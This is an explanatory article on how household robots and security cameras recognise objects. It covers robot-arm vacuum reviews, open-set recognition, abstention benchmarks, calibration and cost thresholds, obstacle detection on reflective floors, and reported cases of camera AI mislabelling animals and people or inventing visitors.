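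Reviewers who tried the arm in 2025 got very different results. RTINGS scattered socks, shoes and other suitable objects in its test room, adding balls of paper in some runs, and measured each stage separately. Rose ran more than 40 tests with paper balls and the occasional sock for Gizmodo's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review*. In *Roborock Saros Z70*, a review for the retailer Galaxus, Keller (2025) counted several kinds of object in a home with cats.

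| Tester | What the tester counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTINGS | Suitable objects that the robot detected | 27% |
| RTINGS | Attempts to pick up an object that succeeded | 78% |
| RTINGS | Objects that it dropped off properly in the box | 79% |
| Tuohy | Socks and paper that landed in the box once the robot had them | about 80% |
| Rose | Tests that ended with paper in the box | 1 in more than 40 |
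| Keller | Mixed objects recognised and put in the right place | 2 of 5 |
| Keller | Shoes put in the right area | 2 of 7 (4 moved) |
| Keller | Cat toys picked up | 1 of 6 |

If the three RTINGS rates apply one after another, the share of suitable objects that ended up in the box was

$$0.27 \times 0.78 \times 0.79 \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. Perfect gripping and placing would raise this only to 27%, while perfect detection would raise it to 62%, so recognition was the main bottleneck in that room. The review gives no counts. Its totals would fit 18 detections, 14 pick-ups and 11 deliveries out of about 67 objects, in which case a couple of extra successes would shift the last two rates noticeably.

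Carpet made recognition much worse. In the two RTINGS runs on carpet, the robot detected 0% and 15% of the suitable objects, compared with 33% to 43% on bare floor, and once ran over a piece of paper it hadn't detected. Some of these misses may be deliberate, given Roborock's rule about fabrics on carpet.

Rose had almost the opposite experience, and better object labels would have done little for him. His robot was fairly good at recognising and picking up balls of paper, except on a patterned rug, but it usually dropped them within about 18 inches of the box. He moved the box, remapped his flat and tried a replacement robot, but none of it helped. The app showed that the robot had correctly identified his slippers, yet in most tests it only nudged them along the floor.

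Android Authority's *Roborock's $2,600 robot vacuum with a mechanical arm is an incredible flex* (2025) reports that its two testers had much the same trouble. The reviewer never saw the robot put paper or a sock in the box on its own. Wirecutter's *This Robot Vacuum Has a Claw* (2025) and Vacuum Wars both put the arm's success rate at about half.

These reviews describe the robot in the months after its launch. Roborock had promised software updates, and Android Authority's testers saw large improvements during their review, so the counts probably understate what the same hardware can do now. They also don't show how a newer robot with an arm would perform.

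### Wrong names on the floor

Tuohy's log is the most useful record of how the robot classified objects, because it separates wrong labels from gripping failures. Besides the slipper, the robot labelled a black flip-flop as a cable and a piece of paper as a plastic bag in one run. On the next run, it picked up the same ball of paper without trouble. The paper hadn't changed, so the mistake must have come from something like the angle, light or distance, and better vision could fix it.

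Lighting seems to matter a good deal. TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review* found the labels fairly accurate in a bright room, but one evening, in dimmer light, the robot mistook two sandals and a sock for carrier bags and left them where they were.

Most of these errors made the robot do too little, but others made it reach for things it should have left. It mistook the tassels of Tuohy's rug for socks and let go when they turned out to be too heavy. Keller's robot wasted a lot of time trying to clear away a cat's ball track that was much too big for it, which is partly why cleaning two rooms took 72 minutes.

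In these reviews, the closest a robot came to tidying away something of value was picking up soft toys. Tuohy's robot picked up small fabric toys that looked like socks, and occasionally a small cat toy or stuffed animal, even though toys weren't on the list. She doesn't say how it labelled them, but "sock" is a reasonable guess, since a small limp tube of fabric could be either. She was pleased with how it handled the toys, and some owners would be glad to have them off the floor. Rodriguez, who tried the robot for Consumer Reports, hoped it would do this. She explains in *We Tried It* that she spreads about a dozen toys round the living room for her cat and hates picking them up before she vacuums. A child who had left a toy rabbit on the rug as part of a game would feel differently about the robot taking it.

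### Asking the owner

A robot can ask its owner directly what to do about an object. According to The Robot Report, when the Roomba j7+ meets an obstacle, it sends a photograph to the owner's phone, and the owner can tell it to avoid the object or clean around it, now and in future. The Z70 has a simpler version, which let Tuohy mark the rug tassels in the app as something not to pick up.

An owner's answer is more useful when the robot can apply it to what it finds later. The tassels will look the same tomorrow, so one correction should be enough. If the owner says "Keep anything with crayon on it", the robot can use its camera to tell which things the owner wants kept. But the robot learns almost nothing about the next receipt from "Keep this receipt", so it has to ask about such items every time or put them somewhere the owner can look through later.

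Roborock's box does roughly the second of these, whether or not by design. The Z70 sorts what it finds into clothing and trash, according to Android Authority, but the set-up suggested in TechRadar's review sends socks and crumpled paper to the same box. Whoever takes the socks out will probably notice a crumpled drawing among the tissues. If the robot has mistaken the drawing for rubbish, the owner then loses a few seconds instead of the drawing. The arm is also off until the owner turns it on, so the owner should expect to find things in the box. But an owner who has emptied many boxes of tissues may stop looking before emptying the next one.

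## Unknown objects, confidence and the cost of a mistake

A robot that dropped things straight into the kitchen bin would need much higher confidence in its labels than one that put them in a box for its owner to sort through. It would also have to handle objects its makers had left out of its label set. For example, a robot with a closed label set of rubbish, clothes and shoe would mislabel an escaped hamster curled up next to crumpled paper on the living-room floor, because it could only choose from those three labels.

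### How an unfamiliar object gets a high score

If the raw scores for the three labels are $s_r$, $s_c$ and $s_s$, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_r}$ gives a confidence in "rubbish" of

$$p_r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_r - s_c)} + e^{-(s_r - s_s)}}$$

This version contains only the gaps between the scores, so it makes no difference whether all three are high or all three are low.

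| Object | Raw score, rubbish | Raw score, clothes | Raw score, shoe | Confidence in "rubbish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used tissue | 9 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.97 |
| Hamster | 1 | −3 | −3.4 | 0.97 |

The tissue looks a lot like the rubbish in the training pictures. The hamster doesn't look much like anything in them, but it looks more like rubbish than like clothes or a shoe, so it gets the same 97%. At most, that number means the object is probably rubbish if it has to be one of the three.

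Designers can add a label for "something else", but the network learns it only from the other things they photographed, which may not include hamsters. They can also keep the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, for example by using the energy score, $\ln(e^{s_r} + e^{s_c} + e^{s_s})$. This is 9.03 for the tissue and 1.03 for the hamster. The two are far apart in this invented example, but real scores for known and unknown objects overlap.

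### Recognising that something is unknown

Open-set recognition means labelling the things on a list and rejecting everything else as unknown. Vision-language models don't always solve this, even though they have learned names for almost everything, because a robot often gives the model a finite list of names and takes the one that best matches the picture. The label set is then closed again.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Each model labelled every picture twice, once with all 1,000 names on its list and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run had to be wrong, so a good system would have given those answers low confidence. With the confidence threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct,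 depending on the model. If every answer had been accepted, 38% to 44% would have been correct, so the confidence scores helped only a little. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct rejected more than 88% of the correct answers.

Raw similarity between picture and name, which keeps the overall level, was a worse guide than softmax in all five models where Miller and colleagues compared the two. Adding names to the list didn't help either, because the models then confused more of them with one another. Half the test pictures had no correct name on the list, which makes the test harsh, since most floors probably have a smaller share of unknown objects. The models are also a few years old. Newer ones match pictures to names more accurately, but a model that always picks the nearest name will still misname anything missing from the list, such as a hamster.

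Detectors can also fail to report an unknown object at all. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained several detectors on 20 categories, including dogs and cats, and tested them on pictures that contained none of the 20. Some of the unknown objects were look-alikes, such as foxes and bears. Scoring methods added to flag unfamiliar detections correctly identified about 14% of the look-alikes as unknown. For detectors trained on street scenes and tested on objects very unlike anything in them, the figure was 3% to 9%. The detectors drew no box around most of the remaining objects. They found look-alikes more easily but were also more likely to label them as a known category.

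A vision system is therefore more likely to mislabel a hamster, and more likely to miss an object unlike anything in its training pictures. Missing an object is the worse error for a vacuum that steers round only what it detects.

These percentages are rough because nobody labels everything in a photograph. If a detector correctly flags an unlabelled traffic cone as unknown, the test counts that as a mistake. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found so many missing labels in one popular test set that its new version has more than four times as many labelled unknown objects as the original.

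### Declining to answer

A vision-language model that answers in free text can output "I can't tell", which researchers call abstaining. Most models rarely abstain unless instructed to.

For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,636 questions that nobody could answer from the pictures of scanned indoor rooms. Some were about objects that weren't there, such as what the teddy bear on a bed was made of when the bed had no teddy bear on it. The table shows how often people and some of the models correctly declined to answer.

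| | All unanswerable questions | Questions with a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 39.7% |
| People | 91.2% | 94.2% |

Robots that take instructions have the same weakness. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 pictures from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out, such as a request to hand over a rubber duck that isn't in the scene. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is built to plan robot actions, refused only 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. A robot that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the improvement doesn't show how many sensible requests the prompted model would also refuse.

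*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes systems in which one model checks another's answer and can overrule it. On exam-style questions with pictures, the versions built on Claude correctly declined 75% to 92% of the unanswerable questions, but answered only 36% to 40% of the answerable ones correctly. One built on GPT-5 was better balanced, correctly declining 64% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answering 59% of the answerable ones.

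Most of these tests use bad questions and bad instructions rather than unfamiliar objects. One test in *Dr. No* (2026), by Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, is closer to the hamster example because the correct answer is missing from the options. The researchers adjusted a few internal features of a small vision-language model to make it more likely to decline to answer. This worked best when the question didn't fit the picture, and less well when the correct answer was missing.

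A model may also correctly judge that a picture doesn't contain the answer to a question when asked to check, but make up an answer when nobody asks it to check. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) treats recognising that the answer is missing and declining to answer unprompted as separate abilities. A robot working alone in a living room depends on the ability to decline unprompted.

### What each mistake costs

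How sure a robot should be depends on how bad its mistakes are. Say that binning a pet costs 1,000 and leaving a piece of litter costs 1, in whatever units the owner likes. If a thing is litter with probability $p$ and a pet otherwise, binning it costs $1000(1-p)$ on average and leaving it costs $p$. The robot should bin it only if

$$1000(1-p) < p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999$$

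When the robot is 97% confident that an object is rubbish, the expected loss is 30 if it bins the object and 0.97 if it leaves it, so it should leave the object even though "rubbish" is very probably right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising this trade-off between making errors and declining to decide.

The robot can act on less confidence if the object might be something less precious than a pet. If binning a wanted drawing is 20 times as bad as leaving litter behind, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952, so 97% confidence that the object is litter is enough. The robot therefore has to estimate what makes up the other 3%.

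In the hamster's case, the other 3% is divided between clothes and shoe. Suppose that binning either also costs 20. Binning the hamster then has an average cost of about 0.6, compared with 0.97 for leaving it, so the robot bins it. The cost of 1,000 isn't counted because the list has no pet on it. Reserving a probability of just 0.1% for "a pet that isn't on the list" would add 1 to the average cost of binning, and the robot would leave the hamster alone. But if the robot reserved 0.1% every time, it would never bin anything, since binning would always cost at least 1 and leaving never costs more than 1. It has to reserve more for things that look unfamiliar, which requires it to recognise them as unfamiliar.

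### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule also assumes good calibration, which is the match between confidence and how often the label is right. For a perfectly calibrated system,

$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

so about 970 of every 1,000 things that score 0.97 really are what the label says.

Doubling all the raw scores in the earlier table is enough to raise the confidence in "rubbish" from 0.97 to 0.9995, which is above the threshold for binning. The order of the labels stays the same, so measured accuracy wouldn't change. If 5 of every 1,000 things that pass the threshold are actually pets, binning them all costs 5,000, while leaving them all would have cost 995. Raising the threshold helps only if the pets tend to score lower than the litter, but the hamster and the tissue score the same.

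Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with the right answers on pictures they have set aside. They might divide all the raw scores by a constant, or fit a curve that converts each confidence into the share of labels that were right. Checking that labels with a score of 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time takes thousands of examples, and the correction is reliable only for pictures like those used to make it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that earlier researchers in question answering found that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the kind of question changes.

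Bad views cause a similar problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a confidence threshold seemed to work on ordinary test videos, but that confidence didn't fall enough when the evidence got worse. By analogy, a camera that sees only a toddler's leg behind the sofa might report nearly as much confidence in its label as one that sees the whole child. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that having vision-language models reason in writing before they answer makes them overconfident, so this isn't a safe remedy.

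Vision-language-action models may not produce a label to attach a confidence to, so researchers estimate how likely the robot is to complete its task. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first study of this subject. They found that the models were poorly calibrated and proposed two corrections that need little computation. One averages the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and the other rescales the confidence separately for each part of the movement. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the model's internal features. A single estimate of success is a poor substitute for a label, because nobody can tell from a low one whether the arm is likely to drop the paper or pick up the hamster.

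### Rare events and false alerts

A calibrated score can also be wrong for a particular home. Suppose a robot's makers calibrated it in thousands of homes, where one in 2,000 things that scored 0.9995 for "rubbish" was a pet. In a home where the hamster gets out every evening, loose pets might be 100 times as common, relative to rubbish, as in those homes. The network would still give the same picture a score of 0.9995, but the odds that the thing is rubbish would fall from about 2,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The robot should then leave it alone.

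The same arithmetic explains why a camera with impressive test scores can send mostly false alerts. Suppose a camera records 1,000 motion clips and one of them shows a person. It recognises 99% of people, and it reports a person in 1% of the clips that don't contain one. On average it will send 0.99 correct alerts and 9.99 false ones, so the share of its "person" alerts that are true is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 9.99} \approx 0.09$$

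or 9%. If one clip in ten showed a person, the same camera would be right in about 92% of its alerts. A maker that tests on a set with plenty of people in it can therefore report high precision quite honestly, while an owner whose camera mostly records a dog gets a very different result.

For half of the alerts in the first home to be true, the camera would have to report people in only 0.1% of the empty clips, a tenth of the current rate. Nearly perfect recall wouldn't help much, since there is only one person to find.

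At 9%, the owner gets ten false alerts for each real one, which is acceptable if missing a person is more than ten times as bad as a false alert. That is probably true of a burglar, provided the owner keeps reading the alerts. The 1% in this calculation is an average over all kinds of clip. If the false alerts all come from one large dog, the owner will get one every time it crosses the hall.

### Learning one home in advance

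A household robot works in one home, so it doesn't need to recognise everything in the world. In *Robot In a Room*, Song, Zhang and Xiao (2015) proposed that a new robot start by scanning its home. Their robot carried four depth cameras on a 1.4-metre shelf. It moved 30 centimetres at a time and turned two full circles at each stop, and nothing else could move during the scan. A program built a three-dimensional map from the pictures and chose a few frames that covered the whole space. Online workers then outlined and named every object in those frames. The researchers estimated that a typical flat would require about 100 dollars and an hour of labelling.

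Afterwards, the robot located itself using walls and other fixed things, removed them from the picture and compared what was left with its library of known objects. If a large area matched nothing, the robot gave it no label and sent the picture to the online workers.

The table shows results from four places, averaged over pixels. Recall is the share of pixels the system got right, and precision is the share of its labels that were right. Leaving a new object unlabelled counted as correct.

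| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program, trained on other rooms | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Same program, retrained on the place itself | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Robot In a Room | 86.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot In a Room, with human help when unsure | 91.0% | 97.1% |

Most of the gain came from retraining on the place itself. The gain would be smaller today, because the program in the first row is long out of date and a current model would start well above 6.7%. The rise in precision from 86% to 97% may be the more lasting result, because it came largely from letting the system leave things unlabelled.

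The hamster would probably match nothing in the library, so the robot wouldn't call it rubbish. But the system relied on the assumption that no movable object changes shape, and Song and colleagues give humans as their example of one that does. Cats and laundry would break the assumption too. Recognition took about ten minutes per frame, though faster computers would reduce that. The four places were an office, a kitchen in an office building, a tea area and a meeting place.

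Litter is a more basic difficulty because most of it has either just come into the house or just changed shape. A crumpled receipt is as unfamiliar to the robot as the hamster is, so a tidying robot would have to ask about nearly everything it was supposed to pick up. The library would be more useful as a list of things never to throw away, but it would still miss new items, such as a drawing made that morning.

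### Asking when unsure

Asking the owner replaces the risk of a mistake with a small, certain inconvenience. If a question bothers the owner by an amount $q$ and the owner always answers correctly, the robot should ask only when $q$ is smaller than both the average loss from binning the object and the average loss from leaving it. For the object with a 97% chance of being litter and a 3% chance of being a pet, the average loss from leaving it is 0.97, where 1 is the trouble of having a tissue on the floor. Many people would find a phone message more trouble than that, so the robot should leave uncertain objects where they are or ask about them all together at the end of the day. If a person is lying motionless on the floor, doing nothing could be disastrous, and the robot should ask at once.

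Robots can ask fewer questions by taking a closer look first. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot that is unsure about a household object picks it up, holds it in front of the camera and passes the picture to a vision-language model. It asks a person only if the model is still unsure or finds that the object doesn't match the request. The researchers count questions per scene as well as successes, which is sensible because Wu and colleagues point to two earlier projects in which robots and other agents tended to ask too many questions. Picking up an object to identify it is fine for a bottle, but a pet such as a hamster may bite or be hurt.

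Asking the owner fails when the robot is confidently wrong, and the Flow 2's hand-over to a model in the cloud fails for the same reason. A robot that gives a hamster a score of 0.9995 for "rubbish" won't ask, so it may consult the owner only on the easy cases and handle the worst ones without help.

### Steering round anything solid

A robot vacuum that treats everything rising from the floor as an obstacle will steer round a hamster, a toddler's leg or a shoe, as well as objects its designers didn't anticipate. But it doesn't tidy anything, cleans less of a cluttered floor, and can't give pet waste a wider margin than a table leg.

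The robot also has to detect the obstacle. Many indoor robots navigate with a laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal slice, so it misses anything lower than the slice. Cameras can detect low objects, but they are less reliable on shiny floors. Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera*, collected 223 short videos of such floors for a dataset called Obstacle on Reflective Ground, which covers 15 scenes and 42 types of obstacle, including cables, phones, glasses and wallets. The floors reflect doors, plants and people, and a program may mistake these reflections for objects in the robot's way.

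Depth cameras didn't solve the problem. When the team tried two of them on reflective floors, one left large holes in its picture of the floor and the other measured completely wrong distances. A single-beam laser scanner wasn't affected by the reflections, but it would miss a phone lying below its beam.

Their own method uses one ordinary camera and the robot's movement. The robot's wheels record how far it has moved, and from this a program predicts where each point on the floor should appear in the next picture. Points that aren't on the floor turn up somewhere else. If the camera is at height $d$ and moves a distance $\Delta$ straight towards a point at height $z$, a program that assumes the point is on the floor will find it out of place by

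$$e = \Delta\, \frac{z}{d - z}$$

as measured along the floor. The team's camera was 60 cm up, and the program compared pictures taken at least 20 cm apart. Over that distance, the top of a sock 2 cm high is out of place by about 7 mm. The reflection of a lamp 1 metre above the floor appears to lie 1 metre below it, so $z$ is negative and the error is 125 mm in the opposite direction. The sign therefore separates real objects from reflections. The program combines this clue with others, such as colour and edges.

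In scenes outside the training data, the method found 77% of the obstacles and reported about two false ones per picture. Four standard networks and the team's earlier method found between 51% and 65%. Strong motion blur reduced the new method's score to 57%, mainly because the smallest objects disappeared. The new method also took almost ten seconds per picture, although Xue and colleagues expect better-written software to make it fast enough for a moving robot.

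The formula also shows why flat things are difficult to detect. A sheet of paper about 0.1 mm thick is out of place by only about 0.03 mm over the same 20 cm. Lowering the camera to the 8 cm height of a robot vacuum raises this to 0.25 mm, still far too small to notice. A vacuum would steer around the child's drawing while it leaned against the table leg, but once the drawing had slipped flat onto the floor, the vacuum would have to recognise it as a drawing to avoid driving over it.

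## Recorded cases of people and animals mislabelled

Owners post funny or frightening camera alerts online but rarely post routine, correct ones such as "dog in the kitchen". Most of the recorded mistakes from real homes therefore come without a count of correct labels.

Such stories reveal little about accuracy, because even a system that is rarely wrong can make enough mistakes to supply newspapers and forums. Wyze, a maker of home cameras, says it has more than 13 million users, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* If one in 100 of them got ten written descriptions a day, that would make 1.3 million descriptions. Even if 99.9% were right, 1,300 would be wrong every day.

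An owner's story often shows what set off a mistake. Reviewers who live with a camera for a week also see the correct alerts, so they can judge roughly how common mistakes are in one house. Measuring an error rate requires a study that checks every answer the system gives against the video, and the rate applies only to the kind of video the researchers chose.

Most of the recent stories involve vision-language models. Wyze introduced written descriptions in early 2025, and Google launched Gemini for Home that October. Amazon's Ring sells a similar feature. BGR's *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)* gives "A dog is tearing up paper towels on the rug" as an example of a message an owner might get. These messages are more specific than the old alerts, so they can be wrong in more ways. For example, a camera that calls a raccoon a bear would have been right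 if it had only reported an animal.

### Animals under the wrong name

In October 2025, Ars Technica reported that Gemini for Home had described a dog in a family room as a deer. Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* reports that, over a week of use, the camera's alerts were generally good at telling people from animals but repeatedly labelled the reviewer's dogs as cats, and cats as dogs.

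Camera owners told The Wall Street Journal that their cameras had mistaken a raccoon, a dog and a fluttering flag for bears, and at least one had called a corgi a pig. Tauf Chowdhury, who was trying Ring's descriptions at his home on Long Island, read that a dark-coloured bear was walking across the paved area. He doubted it, but worried that something the size of a bear might be a person. The video showed a fat raccoon. He decided not to pay for the feature when the free trial ended.

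Some of these errors seem to depend on the country. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relays the complaints of a Reddit user in Australia, which has no wild raccoons. Gemini kept calling cats raccoons even though he had given Australia as his location. In October 2026, Digital Camera World's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* described footage of a European badger that a Ring camera had labelled a skunk. The writer had asked Ring to comment on his theory that it trained its system mainly on American animals.

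Geographic gaps in the training pictures are a plausible cause, but they can't fully explain the errors in Australia. The same user found that Gemini sometimes recognised kangaroos and sometimes called wallabies kangaroos, so it had evidently learned what a kangaroo looks like. Its training data may have included many more pictures of raccoons near dustbins than of kangaroos on driveways. Google could stop the raccoon errors by blocking the label "raccoon" for Australian homes. The cat would then get the next most likely label, which might be "cat" or "possum".

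### People and animals confused with each other

The Australian user also reported that Gemini had described kangaroos and wallabies as people. A kangaroo standing upright is about as tall as a person, so the mistake is understandable, particularly at night.

Cameras in the United States made the opposite error, labelling people as bears and turkeys. Vanessa Soderstrom of Naples, Florida, got an alert from her Blink camera about a brown bear moving in the yard. She had been sweeping the porch in brown sports clothes. A person bent over in brown clothes looks fairly like a bear, which is consistent with Google's warning about people bending over to do housework.

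Stories like these probably understate how often cameras label people as animals. Owners are more likely to check the video when an alert reports a stranger at the door than when it reports a raccoon in the yard, so they may never find out that the raccoon was a person. Soderstrom learned of the error because she was the person the camera had labelled a bear.

### Alerts with nobody there

Soderstrom also got an alert about someone at her sliding glass door and thought a burglar was trying to get in. The camera had picked up the reflection of her niece, who was inside the house. The system correctly detected a human figure but misjudged its location, which is hard to determine from a single camera pointed at glass.

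Other reported errors are harder to trace to anything in the picture. In Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025), one owner said Gemini had reported that his friend David visited and vacuumed the living room, when David hadn't visited and nobody had vacuumed. Another, a man living alone with one dog, read a summary of his day that called him Sarah and mentioned two dogs. A third, whose name isn't Michael, took out the rubbish and then read that "Michael" had done it. Nobody has verified these accounts. Google replied that the features were in early access and that it was working on more accurate identification, partly by using owners' corrections.

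A camera can also send an alert from an empty room without mislabelling anything. Hindustan Times' *Do Security Cameras Make Us Feel Safer or Give Us Unnecessary Frights?* describes a toy-shop owner in New Jersey who got a motion alert from her Ring camera after closing time and saw a dark mist drifting past the shelves. Something in the picture had moved, and the camera hadn't reported a person. Many stories of phantom visitors are like this and shouldn't be counted as recognition errors. We should still expect some false reports of a person now and then, since most clips from an indoor camera contain nobody.

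### How often the labels are right

The makers mostly accept that the mistakes happen. Wyze co-founder Dave Crosby told the Wall Street Journal that his company's descriptions were usually accurate and were improving with owners' feedback, but that the models still had "billions of unique scenarios" to learn. A Ring spokesman said descriptions might occasionally be imprecise. He said more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices were active but didn't disclose how many of their owners use the AI features. Neither company gave an error rate.

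Independent accounts agree that most labels are right. The Journal called the alerts "often spot on", and the Digital Camera World writer's tests in London mostly produced "a person" or a correctly identified pet. A reviewer for 9to5Google thought Google's early version was a good foundation but doubted that the missteps would ever disappear completely.

Researchers at Wyze have since measured the accuracy of the models themselves. In *OpenHome*, Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) selected 1,118 clips that owners had shared on the company's public forum. They chose clips that were hard in ways typical of home cameras, such as night footage, odd viewpoints and recordings that start after the action has begun. AI models drafted four-option questions about the clips, and nine people checked the facts against the video. Each of 32 vision-language models then answered 2,254 questions from one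 frame per second of video, shrunk to about 596 by 335 pixels. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of these models answered correctly.

| Model | Naming the subject | Describing its colour, clothing or size | Counting | Advising the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.5 | 89.2 | 66.1 | 89.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 83.9 | 61.6 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4 | 80.3 | 40.4 | 61.4 |
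| Gemma 4 31B | 45.9 | 78.7 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 29.7 | 63.5 | 32.7 | 35.1 |

Guessing gives 25%, so the scores flatter the models a little. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

and a score of 78.5% corresponds to a $k$ of about 71%. For the last model in the table, $k$ is about 6%. (The wrong options were close to the right one, so a model that guesses may do better or worse than chance.)

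Even the best model therefore misnamed the subject in more than a fifth of the questions. The share of wrong alerts in an ordinary home may be different. People post clips on a forum because something unusual happened, and the subjects include opossums, bobcats and a monkey that pushed the camera over. A typical day's footage of the same two dogs should be much easier. But a home camera has to name the subject without four options to choose from, which should be harder. Only 8% of the questions came from indoor cameras, so they provide little evidence about scenes such as a cat lying on laundry.

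There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Wang and colleagues don't report how well people score on the questions, so some may be unanswerable in practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which came fourth and second, also helped to draft the questions. All the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Even so, the gap between old and new models is too large for these problems to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, scored 19 points lower on naming than Gemini 4 Argon, so a current model may perform better than stories from the launch of Gemini for Home suggest. A camera that uses a small model to save money, or to keep the video at home, won't get that benefit.

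### Where invented details come from

A vision-language model writes its description piece by piece. If $I$ is the picture and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the words, the probability of a whole description is

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid I, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each word the model writes depends on the picture and on the words already written. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. This helps when the picture is clear but hurts accuracy when the picture is ambiguous.

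One of the Gizmodo reviewer's summaries began by describing his dog as a black cat that ran to the house and sat by the door. Suppose the picture alone favoured "dog" over "cat" by 3 to 2, but the words "a black" doubled the odds of "cat". The odds would then be 4 to 3 for "cat", and a model that picks the most likely word would write it. Real models don't separate the two influences so neatly. Once the model has written "cat", the rest of the sentence follows from that word and may include details that suit a cat. The finished sentence doesn't show how close the choice was.

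*NoLan* (2026) looks for this effect in LLaVA, an older open vision-language model. LLaVA has an image encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a language model, which turns the features and a question into words. The task was to say whether particular objects were in a picture. The image encoder alone could detect the objects accurately, but the complete model still reported things that weren't there, so something after the encoder overrode the correct information.

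The study then compared the model's probabilities for its next word with the picture, $p_m$, and without it, $p_u$. One measure of the difference is

$$D(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_w p_m(w) \ln \frac{p_m(w)}{p_u(w)}$$

which is zero when the picture makes no difference at all. It was markedly smaller for the questions on which the model invented an object. In those cases the model was answering more nearly as it would have with no picture. This doesn't prove that the language model caused the errors, since a dark or confusing picture would also change the probabilities very little.

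*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) warns that tests on small models can exaggerate the problem, but its own test found that vision-language models often report an essential part of an object as visible when it has been removed from the picture, such as an aeroplane's engines. Some models also rejected the correct answer when an outside tool supplied it. Similarly, if a home camera shows only a toddler's arm and leg behind a sofa, a model might describe her as looking at the television, because children on living-room floors often are, although her face is out of sight.

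In the extreme case, a model answers questions about a picture it was never given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes work by Asadi and colleagues, who call these confident and often correct answers "mirages". They suspect that models also guess this way when a picture is present, which would be hard to notice when the guess was right.

It also makes test scores harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examines how scores change when researchers weaken the visual evidence, and cautions that a good score needn't imply good perception. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues put each question to three models without the video. If all three answered correctly, they rewrote the question, and if all three still answered correctly, they dropped it. A question that two of the three could guess would have stayed in. Such guessing may partly explain why Gemini 4 Argon did better at advising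 the owner than at naming what was in the clip, since sensible advice is easier to guess than a species. The clips used for advice also had more people and less night footage than those used for naming.

No comparable study has measured how often home cameras report a visitor who doesn't exist. The owner's story about David and the vacuum cleaner fits the pattern, and a commenter quoted by Android Authority offered the same explanation for the invented names. In its reply, Google instead pointed to face recognition, which all the Gemini descriptions rely on. Face recognition could attach the wrong name from the owner's list to a face, but it's not obvious how it could produce a name the owner had never entered.

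### A day's clips in one summary

Google's Home Brief condenses a day of camera events into a few paragraphs. A Gizmodo reviewer's Brief for one Wednesday listed several dogs, a person in a teal jacket leaving, and someone with a backpack arriving. He has two dogs, and the jacket and backpack belonged to the same person. Later, according to the Brief, somebody sat down to look into a box. The reviewer was actually taking the box to the recycling bin, and he neither sat down nor looked inside. He wrote that the summary made his house sound as if it were under siege.

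A summary written from earlier descriptions would produce errors like these easily. Suppose the camera records 20 clips in a day and describes each one correctly 95% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one description is wrong is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

so nearly two days in three would include a mistake that the summary could repeat. The summary can also make it worse. One description that calls a dog a cat is wrong about ten seconds of video, but "a cat visited in the morning" is wrong about the day. If ten correct descriptions each mention "a dog", the text doesn't reveal whether ten dogs came past or one dog came past ten times. A model reading only the text could discount a lone "cat" among 19 dogs only if it had some reason to think they were all the same animal.

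It isn't clear that Home Brief works this way. Google's help page lists the Brief alongside the descriptions of single events and doesn't say whether the Brief is drawn from them. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* says Gemini processes "hours of sensor and video data" for the Brief and uses what it knows about the household, so the model may go back to the footage. It would still count one dog as several unless it matched the animal from clip to clip, so either design could have produced the reviewer's Wednesday Brief.

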